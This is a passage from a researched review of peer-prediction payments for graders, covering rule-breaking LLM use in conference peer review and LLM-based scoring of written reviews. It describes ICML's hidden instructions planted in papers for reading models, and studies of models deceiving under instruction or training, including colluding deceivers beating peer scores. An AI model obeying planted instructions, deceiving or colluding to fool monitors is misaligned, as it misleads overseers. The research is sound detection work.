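| Preferred answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made a large difference only for preferences between answers. There, the 10th percentile across trials was 0.43 with ordinary Correlated Agreement, meaning that cheaters tended to outscore real workers, and 0.77 with the adjustment. In most cases, the requester could do better than ordinary Correlated Agreement by having a model label only half the items. But the test treated all the original workers as honest, and some may have been cheating too.

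Many graders use language models even when the rules forbid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers and organisers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. Some reviewers were under a complete ban, while others could use models to understand papers and polish their reviews but not to judge the work. Of 732 respondents under the ban, 22.5 percent said they had used a model anyway. Of 425 under the looser rules, 36.5 percent reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The survey was anonymous, but it was voluntary and excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught breaking the rules.

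The conference detected a much lower rate of rule-breaking than the survey suggests. It hid instructions in the papers for any model reading them to include two particular phrases in its output. This method flagged about 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers responsible. The method could catch only reviewers who gave the paper to a model and left both phrases in the review.

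Reviewers who ask a model what is wrong with a paper may all make the same criticisms, though those who use it to correct their grammar can still judge independently. Under the looser rules, 41 percent of respondents had used a model to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention, and 15 percent had asked it to identify strengths or weaknesses. One respondent admitted that a model might have influenced their final judgement.

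The conference also randomly moved 1,686 papers from the looser rules to the ban. It accepted 27.0 percent of them, compared with 26.5 percent of the 15,191 that stayed under the looser rules, and the two groups' average scores were almost identical. But reviewers could share more mistakes without changing the average score, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare how often reviewers of the same paper agreed. The ban also didn't separate users from non-users. Software for detecting machine-written text classified only 48 percent of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent for those assigned to the looser rules.

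Spot checks have the same weakness if the trusted evaluator uses the model too. The survey included 160 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, and 47 percent of them had used a language model for that work, mostly to polish text or summarise reviews. A few had asked it to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In the earlier example, a careful grader matches the trusted evaluation 85 percent of the time. If a grader could match it just as often by copying the output of the evaluator's model, no rate of checking would make reading worth the effort.

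## Whether the payments rank graders by quality

Even when a payment rewards honest grading most on average, a careful grader can end up with less than a careless one. In the running example, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, an honest grader averages 0.08 points per payment, and one who says "high" at random 65 percent of the time averages zero. But each payment is 1, 0 or −1, so chance can outweigh that difference over many payments. The guesser is ahead nearly a third of the time after 20 payments, and 5 percent of the time after about 400.

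Graders who care only about average earnings have no reason to mind if payments don't rank them by quality, but a requester who uses the payments to decide whom to keep does. Students may mind too. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that an A with probability 0.8 and an F with probability 0.2 is not the same as a B. They use the term *measurement integrity* for how well payments reflect the quality of each grader's reports. Payments might only separate the better half of a class from the worse half, or they might put everyone in order. At best, their size also shows how much the graders differ in quality.

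### A simulated course and a real one

Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated a course with 500 students and between 1 and 15 assignments. Each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Some students were harsher than others, and those who made more effort gave less erratic grades. The researchers measured a grader's quality by the squared distance between her grades and the true scores.

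The simplest payment they tested deducts the squared distance between a student's grade and the average of all four grades for the submission. They compared it with output agreement, the peer truth serum and several payments for shared information, one of which is equivalent to Correlated Agreement. They also built versions that first fit a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. A model-based information payment uses these estimates to calculate how much more likely two particular students are to give a pair of grades to the same submission than to different ones. Two students share too few submissions to estimate this from their grades alone, so without the model the payment has to use one estimate for the whole class.

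To test resistance to dishonesty, the researchers had one student in a class of 100 switch from honest grading to a simple strategy that between 10 and 90 of her classmates were already using. They then counted how many places she gained in the class ranking by payment.

| Payment | Ranking of honest graders | Gains from misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average grade | Among the best | Large |
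| Squared distance from the model's estimate | Among the best | Large |
| Output agreement | Fairly good | Yes |
| Model-based mutual information | Mostly better than output agreement | Almost none |
| Model-based Hellinger distance (a related measure) | Mostly better than output agreement | Few |
| Peer truth serum | Poor | Few |
| Correlated Agreement | Poor | Some |

When everyone was honest and there were many assignments, the two squared-distance payments correlated almost perfectly with true quality. Determinant mutual information needs at least 22 shared submissions on an eleven-point scale, so it paid every student zero until the researchers changed the setting.

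Under the squared-distance payments, graders could rise in the ranking most reliably by *hedging*, or reporting a grade halfway between their own impression and the class average. Giving everyone a 10 also worked well once most classmates did so, except under the model-based mutual information payment. Adding random noise never helped.

The researchers repeated the tests with four semesters of grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five payments ranked graders most accurately on average. However, the grades treated as true came partly from an algorithm that used the students' peer grades, which favours payments that reward closeness to the consensus.

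### Why incentives and measurement conflict

Protecting against dishonesty can add noise to every grader's score. Under output agreement, the honest grader in the running example matches an honest partner 62.5 percent of the time, and the random guesser matches 54.5 percent of the time. The gap is again 0.08, but without the penalty for chance agreement the variance is half as large, so after 20 reports the guesser is ahead a quarter of the time instead of nearly a third. But a grader who always says "high" matches 65 percent of the time and outranks them both, an advantage that the penalty removes.

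Hedging raises a grader's payment for a different reason. Suppose essays deserve 7 points on average, a student thinks one deserves 10, and her errors vary as much as the true scores do. Because of regression to the mean, her best estimate is 8.5. A report of 8 or 9 will therefore usually be closer to the true score, and to her classmates' average, than the 10 she perceived. The payment rewards accuracy, but the organiser wanted independent impressions to average. If everybody hedges, adding graders no longer brings the average closer to the true score, because they all score excellent essays too close to the middle.

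Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested payments that nobody had studied before, but none did much better on both counts. The model-based information payments gave the best balance. The simulation favored them somewhat because its students behaved much as the fitted model assumes, although the researchers deliberately generated the grades with a different model.

### Correcting for the errors of peers

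If the requester could learn the truth later, she could ask graders for the probability that an essay is good and pay them using a strictly proper scoring rule. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) imitate this by scoring each forecast against another grader's verdict and correcting for the errors in that verdict.

In the running example, the reference grader says "low" about 15 percent of good essays and "high" about 45 percent of bad ones. Suppose a grader gives an essay a 0.8 probability of being good, and the scoring rule pays 1 minus the squared error. With the truth available, she would earn 0.96 if the essay is good and 0.36 if it is bad. The surrogate rule pays her:

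- (0.55 × 0.96 − 0.15 × 0.36) / 0.4 = 1.185 if the reference grader says "high"
- (0.85 × 0.36 − 0.45 × 0.96) / 0.4 = −0.315 if the reference grader says "low"

The divisor is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the essay is good, she averages 0.85 × 1.185 − 0.15 × 0.315 = 0.96. If it is bad, she averages 0.45 × 1.185 − 0.55 × 0.315 = 0.36. These are the amounts she would have earned if she had been scored against the truth.

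To find the error rates, the organiser counts how often one randomly chosen grader says "high" (65 percent), how often two graders of the same essay both say it (46.25 percent) and how often three all do (35.26 percent). This gives three equations in three unknowns, which are the share of good essays and the two error rates. If graders report probabilities, she first uses a random draw to turn each into a verdict, so a forecast of 0.8 becomes "high" 80 percent of the time.

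The same three frequencies also fit a class that reverses every report. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the organiser knows whether more or fewer than half the items are good. In the running example, exactly half the items are good, so she would have to assume instead that graders do better than chance. Honesty is then a dominant strategy if there are enough tasks and graders and the others' reports carry some information about the truth.

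Liu and colleagues tested the scores on the same 14 sets of human forecasts as Wang and colleagues. They measured the correlation between people's peer scores and their true scores under the quadratic rule. It exceeded 0.8 in nine sets for surrogate scores, in at most six for a method that scores forecasts against an adjusted average of everybody's forecasts, in at most two for determinant mutual information, and in none for Correlated Agreement or the peer truth serum. The last three were designed for verdicts, not probabilities, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. When the researchers measured accuracy only by how well people ordered the events, all the methods performed about equally well. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies surrogate scoring to forecasts of whether published studies will replicate, and gives more weight to forecasts with higher scores.

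The correction assumes that the tasks are similar, that each grader behaves the same way on all of them, and that graders err independently. If all the graders judge essays by length rather than quality, their verdicts always agree and the estimated error rates are zero. The organiser then treats length as the truth when scoring them. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption and say that no mechanism can handle them without ground truth.

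*Data Reliability Scoring* (2025) presents a related method that ranks whole sets of labels. It assumes that the organiser has another observation of each item, such as a second reader's verdict. She groups the items by a contributor's label and compares the observations across groups. In the running example, if every label is correct, the second reader says "high" about 85 percent of the essays labelled good and 45 percent of those labelled bad. If the contributor mislabels one essay in ten of each kind, the groups become more alike, at 81 and 49 percent.

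The score, called the *Gram determinant*, measures how distinct the groups are. With two labels and two possible observations, it is the square of the difference between the percentages, so it falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Changing the second reader's accuracy would change both scores in the same proportion, so the ranking of contributors who label the same items would stay the same. But a contributor who swaps the two labels gets the same score as an accurate one.

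### Noise, thresholds and risk

Noise also makes effort more expensive to motivate, because extra care raises a grader's chance of winning by less when scores are noisy. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two graders compete for one prize. The quality of a grader's reports is her effort plus luck with a standard deviation of 1, and her score is that quality plus noise. If the noise varies as much as quality does, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, and the prize has to be 41 percent larger than without noise to motivate the same effort.

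The general measure is a payment's *sensitivity*, the rate at which the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. Xu and colleagues prove that ranking payments by sensitivity or by measurement integrity gives the same order when there are many graders and the scores follow a bell curve. In their simulations, Correlated Agreement became more competitive with spot checks as each grader did more tasks, while output agreement did not.

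A requester who keeps only the best tenth of graders also changes the incentives, because graders then care about passing a cut-off rather than about their average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show how this can undo the guarantee of honesty. Under the peer truth serum in the running example, the top payment of $2.86 is for a match on "low". An honest grader gets it 16 percent of the time, and a grader who always says "low" gets it 35 percent. The honest grader earns more on average, but the grader who always says "low" does better if only the top payment counts.

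A grader who wants to avoid the worst result may also have a reason to lie. Suppose the organiser uses Correlated Agreement with two essays, and uses each once for the bonus and once for the penalty. An honest grader gets the lowest possible score 7 percent of the time, while a grader who gives both essays the same verdict never does.

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for payments which guarantee that, if the others are honest, an honest grader is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. The ordinal-agreement payment guarantees this for rankings. For verdicts and grades, the organiser can use the lottery that Miller and colleagues suggested, in which a grader's final score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. But the lottery removes most of the score's sensitivity, which falls to a tenth of its original value with output agreement on 100 essays. The organiser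 can recover much of it by dividing the essays into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. Even so, Correlated Agreement ends up with no more than half its original sensitivity.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Zhang and colleagues propose *enforced agreement*. The organiser decides in advance how many "high" reports each grader should have, such as 50 out of 100. If a grader gives 65, the organiser changes 15 of them at random to "low" before counting matches. In the running example, an honest grader then matches an honest partner on about 56 essays, and a grader who always says "high" matches on 50. Under plain output agreement, the honest grader would match on 62.5 and the other on 65.

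In simulations with error patterns from real labelling data, enforced agreement was more sensitive than the other payments with this guarantee, unless the two answers were almost equally common. In another simulation, 50 workers received a bonus if they scored above a cut-off that about a quarter of them would reach. Enforced agreement with this bonus cost less than any of the payments proportional to the score, especially when the organiser wanted high effort. With three or more possible grades, enforced agreement loses its guarantee for graders who care about more than their average score. Of the remaining options, the peer truth serum with separate lotteries did best in the tests.

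### Picking the best tenth

Even a high correlation leaves many mistakes at the top. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, the graders with the highest tenth of scores include:

| Correlation between score and quality | Truly in the best tenth | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 69% | under 1% |

A correlation of 0.8 is enough to keep out nearly all the below-average graders, but not to identify the best tenth reliably. Surrogate scores exceeded that correlation in nine of the 14 sets of forecasts.

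Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared five peer scores on the same data. The five lists of the top 30 percent of forecasters had about half their names in common, and only about 60 percent of the people on them were actually in the top 30 percent. Averaging the top scorers' forecasts still gave a mean error of 0.22 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.29 for the average of everybody. But in two of the 14 sets, the average of everybody was more accurate than every peer-selected group.

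The forecasters had made between 28 and 90 forecasts each, on average. A student who grades four essays a week needs seven weeks to grade 28, so there is little reason to trust a ranking made after the first assignment.

If graders gain nothing from a high rank, the evidence from courses favours scoring them by their distance from the consensus, after correcting for harshness. If their pay or place depends on the rank, they have a reason to hedge, and the model-based mutual information payment has better support. In either case, the requester would do better to drop the lowest scorers and average the rest than to rely on the few highest scorers. If she can get some trusted evaluations, she could use them to check graders who often disagree with the others, because a good grader who is outvoted gets a low score under all these payments.

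## Scoring written reviews and answers

All the payments so far require reports from a short list, such as "high" and "low" or a scale of grades. A written review contains much more information, but two honest reviewers of the same paper almost never write the same sentence, so a bonus for matching would pay almost nobody. The payments that subtract chance agreement depend on how often each pair of reports occurs, and in free text almost every pair occurs only once. The truth serum would require reviewers to forecast other people's wording. The original payment needs only the probability of one report given another, but until recently nobody could estimate this probability for whole paragraphs.

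Language models can now supply the estimate. A model assigns a probability to each next *token* (a word or part of a word), given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. The organiser takes the review she wants to score, the *source*, and a reference grader's review of the same paper, the *target*. She then measures how much the source raises the target's probability:

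score = log P(target given source) − log P(target)

Suppose the target is "The trial has no control group", and the model gives that sentence a probability of 0.0002 before it reads any source.

| Source | Probability of the target after reading the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody compared these patients with untreated ones" | 0.004 | ln 20 = 3.0 |
| "The methods do not seem rigorous" | 0.0003 | ln 1.5 = 0.4 |
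| "The comparison with untreated patients is convincing" | 0.0001 | ln 0.5 = −0.7 |

The specific criticism scores highest, although it shares no words with the target. If the model's probabilities are right, the average score over many papers is the mutual information between the two reviewers' texts.

### Paying for written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a payment. The basic version pays the reviewer log P(target given source) and leaves out log P(target). She can't affect log P(target), so leaving it out doesn't change which review is best for her.

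A reviewer who has read only the abstract can make the target more probable by mentioning the right topic. The second version therefore also shows the model the abstract. In the example, suppose the abstract mentions that every patient received the drug, and this alone raises the target's probability from 0.0002 to 0.002. A review that only repeats this fact would gain ln 10 = 2.3 under the basic version and nothing under the second. A review that explains why it is a flaw, and so raises the probability to 0.006, would still gain ln 3 = 1.1 under the second version.

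Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium under both versions. The proof assumes that a careful reviewer notices everything a superficial one does and more, and that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. The larger the model's errors, the more a reviewer might gain by being careless or dishonest.

Similar writing styles can also make one review a good predictor of another. To remove this effect, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each conference review in a standard format before an open model, Llama 2, calculated the probabilities. Some commercial models don't give users access to these probabilities, so another version has GPT-4 split the target into separate judgements and rate the source's agreement with each, from 3 (strongly supports) to −3 (strongly contradicts).

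Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020, and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Swapping a review for one of a different item, or deleting every other sentence, lowered the average score. The researchers then replaced conference reviews with ones that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written after receiving the paper. The last column below assumes that score differences follow a bell curve, which they roughly did.

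| Version | Replacement written by | Average fall in score | Standard deviation | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| Basic | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| Discounting the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| Discounting the abstract | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

Discounting the abstract helped, but GPT-4 would still have come out ahead of the human reviewer in more than a third of single comparisons. The researchers assumed that the human reviews were better and didn't check them individually. They also paid nobody, so the test doesn't show whether the payment would make reviewers more careful.

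### Comparing judges when no reference answer exists

The same score can rank human or machine judges on tasks with no correct answer for comparison. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) call their measure GEM, for "generative estimator for mutual information". It keeps the term log P(target) because it is meant to measure how much a review adds.

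The researchers first tested GEM on about 180 student reviews of project proposals. An instructor had graded the reviews for quality. GEM's ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with the instructor's, or 0.48 after discounting a short summary of each proposal. A *model judge*, in this case GPT-4o rating the reviews directly, had a higher correlation, 0.54. But on reviews from ICLR 2023, the judge's ratings rose when the researchers rephrased the reviews, padded them with meaningless sentences, or replaced them with reviews that another model had written from the abstract alone. GEM scores didn't rise significantly in any of these tests.

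The ranking of judges also depends on what information the organiser discounts. When Xu and colleagues discounted the abstract, several large models still outscored the human reviewers at ICLR. When they also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that authors had stated in their own papers, the human reviewers came first. The researchers suggest that models repeat the limitations that authors admit to, while people often don't.

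Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested Lu and colleagues' mechanism on translations, summaries and reviews in ten domains. They had GPT-4o-mini write some texts in good faith and others that distorted the content or showed little effort. The good-faith texts had higher average scores in every domain. When the researchers compared pairs of texts about the same item, two good-faith texts outscored a good-faith text paired with a bad one between 64 and 74 percent of the time in nine domains. For conference reviews the figure was 42 percent, which is worse than chance.

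Robertson and Koyejo's measure avoids estimating the probability of a text. They ask a model whether two texts have the same source, and subtract the rate of "yes" answers for unrelated texts from the rate for related ones, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract chance agreement. This did slightly better than chance on conference reviews, at 54 percent. But it gave genuine human reviews an average of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for both low-effort machine reviews and machine reviews that misstated the results. The other reviews in the comparison came from the same model, which probably put the human reviewers at a disadvantage. Robertson and Koyejo warn that such a score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness".

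Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes GEM's creators, later ran a harder test in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers. They counted how often each measure rewarded a manipulation that added no information, and how often it failed to penalise a change that removed some. They also introduced a measure that splits the reference text into separate claims, uses a model to judge whether the candidate text supports each one, and subtracts the candidate's support for claims taken from an unrelated text.

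| Measure | Manipulations rewarded, out of 30 | Losses of information not penalised, out of 37 | Correlation with human ratings of reviews (two datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.46 and 0.48 |
| Same-source question, whole texts | 0 | 15 | 0.29 and 0.04 |
| Claim by claim | 0 | 3 | 0.20 and 0.47 |
| Four model judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 | 0.46–0.54 and 0.53–0.63 |

GEM failed a rephrasing test of the kind it had passed in 2024, perhaps because the new instructions let the model reorganise the review as well as polish it. Rephrasing raised its score by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for the two most robust judges. A model judge would be better for rating texts whose authors don't know about the rating. If authors can adapt to the score, the claim-by-claim measure has the best record so far, though a model trained to maximise it might find manipulations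 that these tests didn't include.

### A weak expert and stronger participants

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the score to detect deception in language models and to train it out of them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and a separate model serves as the *expert*. In each round, one participant's answer is the source and another's is the target. The expert estimates the probability of the target answer with and without seeing the source answer, and the source participant earns the log probability with it minus the log probability without it. The roles rotate through all pairs of participants. A participant earns nothing as the target, but it isn't told which role it has. The expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

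Two theorems support the method. The first shows that if all participants and experts have a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payment. Experts have a reason to be honest if the organiser uses the logarithmic rule to pay them for accurate predictions. The proof shows that a participant who lies while everyone else is honest never earns more than they would by being honest, but it does not show that they always earn less.

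The second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that participants and experts draw them from the same population and the differences are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be within a small margin ε of the best strategy. The number needed of each is

(16 × B / ε) × ln(B / ε + K / δ)

where K is the number of possible answers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. B adds two limits, both on a logarithmic scale: how much one answer can change the probability of another, and how far two priors can differ on the probability of an answer. Suppose each limit is 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7, and ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. A question with four possible answers then needs 320 × ln 100, or about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, the same limits give about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may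 also work, but the main experiments used only a few participants and often a single expert, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

For those experiments, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics and medicine to law and philosophy. They required written answers and used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then four copies of Llama 3.1 answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. Training the damaged model to prefer answers with high peer scores over answers with low ones recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it recovered more than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge did.

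Qiu and colleagues also compared peer scores with model judges as detectors of deception, using honest and deceptive versions of the same model. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than guessing. Peer scores still detected deception when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and tended to work better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often predict the target from the question alone, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its prediction more and earns a lower score.

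This pattern has exceptions. In one test, the participants were honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The honest version scored higher on 79 percent of questions when the expert had 0.36 billion parameters and on only 44 percent when it had 3 billion, which fits the pattern. But when the expert was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as large as the participants, the honest version scored higher on 74 percent.

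Peer scores were also much better at detecting deception than at detecting mistakes. Their correlation with whether an individual answer was correct was 0.19 for a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.04 and −0.16 for experts with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter judge's scores, it was 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong variable are always fairly low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. Averages over whole domains correlated well with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02) or general knowledge (−0.56).

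The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones are now available. Most of the deceptive participants lied because they were instructed to. The researchers also found similar trends with a model that had learned to mislead people while training on human feedback, but that model was small and had not learned to deceive this particular scoring system. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet.

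Neither theorem rules out collusion. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants mostly still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three participants were deceptive.

### Errors that models share

The score rewards an answer for predicting other answers, so it favours the truth only if the other answers also depend on the truth. Suppose a question has four options. Three participants honestly choose the same wrong option, and the fourth chooses the right one. The expert initially gives each option a probability of 0.25. After seeing one participant's choice, it gives a probability of 0.7 that another participant will choose the same option and 0.1 for each of the other three options. A match scores ln(0.7/0.25)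 = 1.03 and a mismatch scores ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. Each mistaken participant averages 0.38 when compared with the other three participants, while the correct one averages −0.92.

Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed participants should still have an advantage, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This could work for an expert that recognised the trap. The researchers repeated their tests with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and weak experts still did better. This is good evidence that the method doesn't merely reward similarity to an honest majority. But models told to lie may invent different falsehoods, whereas models with similar training data may honestly believe the same one. The method can then reward the mistake without contradicting the theorems, because they concern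 honest reports of belief.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

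Numerical forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, compared with 53 percent for three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

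Adding more models of the same kind as participants therefore gives the organiser little protection against a shared mistake. She needs some targets from people, or from other sources whose errors are less related. Human reviewers can't supply such targets if they all submit a model's text as their own. Xu and colleagues point out that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, GEM might rank GPT-4o as the best reviewer.

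## What graders do when they compete with the people they grade

When only some of the participants can win, each has a reason to mark the others down. In the earlier example of three colleagues and one award, C could raise the probability of winning from 50% to 100% by not nominating B. Olckers and Walsh point out that ranking or grading creates the same temptation.

A grader who competes with the people she grades gains by marking down close rivals. Suppose the best ten of 30 essays win a prize, and each essay's score is the average of four marks out of ten. A student whose own essay averages 7.0 is marking one that would average 7.4. If she takes two points off her mark, its average falls to 6.9 and she moves ahead of it, which could decide who gets tenth place. Taking two points off her mark for an essay that would average 4.0 or 9.5 does nothing for her. She also gains nothing from harshness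 if every essay above a fixed score wins the same prize, because another student's success then doesn't affect whether she wins.

### Ratings that decide promotions

Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, looked for this behaviour in the records of a Chinese professional service firm. From 2010 to 2014, 153 employees rated everyone in their department, including themselves, on a scale from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee needed a rating in the top half of their level in the department. They also had to meet objective requirements for attendance, academic qualifications, project experience and length of service.

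The researchers used the objective requirements as a benchmark. If raters are honest, meeting the requirements should affect an employee's ratings in the same way whether or not the rater is a rival. The table shows the estimated difference, in points, from the rating that a colleague of another rank would give someone who had not met the requirements.

| Rater | Employee has not met the requirements | Employee has met the requirements |
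|---|---|---|
| Colleague of another rank | 0 | +0.17 |
| Colleague of the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Once employees had met the requirements, colleagues of another rank graded them 0.17 points higher, while colleagues of the same rank, who were competing for the same promotions, graded them 0.33 points lower. Most of the distortion came from these rivals' generosity to unqualified employees, since they graded qualified ones almost as high as other colleagues did. Huang et al. suggest that the generosity may have been a way to hide the bias against strong competitors. The records can't rule out that it was ordinary kindness to colleagues who were behind.

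The distortion had a limited effect on overall ratings, because the average rating from colleagues of other ranks correlated at 0.98 with the overall average. Huang and colleagues estimated that dropping same-rank ratings would have left the chance of promotion unchanged in 47 percent of cases. Across all cases, the change in that chance had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Employees also favoured themselves, as their own ratings put them at the 57th percentile of their department on average, while their actual results put them at the 51st.

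### Laboratory contests

Experiments can show more directly whether competition causes the harshness, because the researchers choose the prize. Olckers and Walsh describe one by Balietti and colleagues, in which 144 students in an art competition each graded three others. When the winners had to share a prize, students gave lower scores to direct competitors than to other participants. When any number of students could win and each winner received the same prize, they scored both groups about the same.

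In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, 224 students prepared letters and addressed the envelopes by hand. Each then counted the letters seven others had finished and rated the quality of their work. When these reports decided who received a bonus, students undercounted the letters and lowered the quality ratings. They did this more through the ratings, probably because a harsh opinion is harder to disprove than a wrong count. Huang and colleagues mention that people in the same experiment also worked less hard when they expected others to sabotage them.

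The rules of a contest also affect whom people sabotage. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues with groups of two men and two women. The two best performers in each group received higher pay, and participants could under-report how many tasks the others had completed. When a quota guaranteed higher pay to at least one woman, women became more likely to sabotage the other woman, who was now their closest rival. Men sabotaged men and women equally.

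### Favouring friends and family

Graders may also want other people to win. Hussam, Rigol and Roth studied this in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2020), with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. In groups of about five neighbours, the owners ranked themselves and one another on income, profits and assets. The researchers told a random half of the groups that the rankings were only for research. They told the other half that whoever their neighbours ranked highest would get extra tickets in a lottery for $100 grants.

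The researchers compared the rankings with what each owner had reported in an earlier survey. When no grants were at stake, an owner whose average ranking was ten percentiles higher was 2.4 percentiles higher in reported income, profits or assets. When grants were at stake, that difference fell by 30 percent, to 1.7 percentiles. It fell by 34 percent for individual neighbours' rankings, so averaging several rankings removed little of the distortion, although it did make them more accurate.

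Owners tended to rank relatives and close friends too high. To find friendships that people might not admit to, Hussam and colleagues had asked each owner to name every other member's closest friend in the group. The extra tickets went to people with the highest income, profits or assets, so some owners may also have ranked poorer neighbours too high to help them. The researchers argue that this can't explain all of the distortion, because owners also favoured their relatives and friends.

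The researchers also tested whether paying for honesty would help by randomly offering some groups payments based on the robust Bayesian truth serum, which scores each person's answers and forecasts against other people's. When grants were at stake and the rankings were private, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of the rankings people gave others. With payments, each ten-percentile increase in an owner's ranking predicted an increase in true rank that was 1.4 percentiles larger than without them. The standard error was 0.8, so the true effect could be between about zero and twice that estimate. The payments didn't improve the way people ranked themselves.

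Another treatment made owners show their rankings to the group. This improved accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had no significant effect when grants were at stake. Hussam and colleagues suggest that an audience can make owners more or less honest, since some neighbours want honesty and relatives want a high rank.

Participants never saw the payment formula. The researchers told them only that honest people would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of that assurance. The assurance was probably true. Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, tested the same formula in the field and found evidence that honest answers gave respondents the best expected result, given their own beliefs.

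The payments may also have worked because there was little to gain from lying. Each top ranking earned only one extra ticket, worth about 80 cents in a group of five people with 20 tickets each and one grant. Participants didn't know this and may have thought the ticket was worth more. But a promotion or a place at a leading conference is worth far more, and an organiser might have to pay much more to outweigh the gain from lying.

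### Detecting manipulation from rankings

If graders give scores, a selfish grader's simplest strategy is to give everyone the lowest one. An organiser can detect this by comparing the scores with those of people who aren't competing. The comparison fails if graders lower some scores and raise others, as the employees in the Chinese firm may have done. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, therefore designed a test for rankings that checks whether graders' rankings tend to help their own work:

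1. For each grader, the organiser finds the final position of that grader's own work. She subtracts the average position it would have had if the grader had ranked the assigned works in random order. A negative result means that the ranking helped.
2. She adds up the results for all graders.
3. She repeats the calculation many times with the authors shuffled, pretending that each grader wrote some other work that they didn't rank.
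4. If the real total is lower than about 95 percent of the shuffled totals, she concludes that some graders manipulated their rankings.

The test works because an honest ranking doesn't depend on which work is the grader's own, so shuffling the authors should make no systematic difference. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. The proof assumes that the organiser assigns works at random and that graders' honest errors are unrelated to their own work. Good students may well be more accurate graders, which would break the second assumption, but in simulations of that case the false alarm rate stayed within the 5 percent limit.

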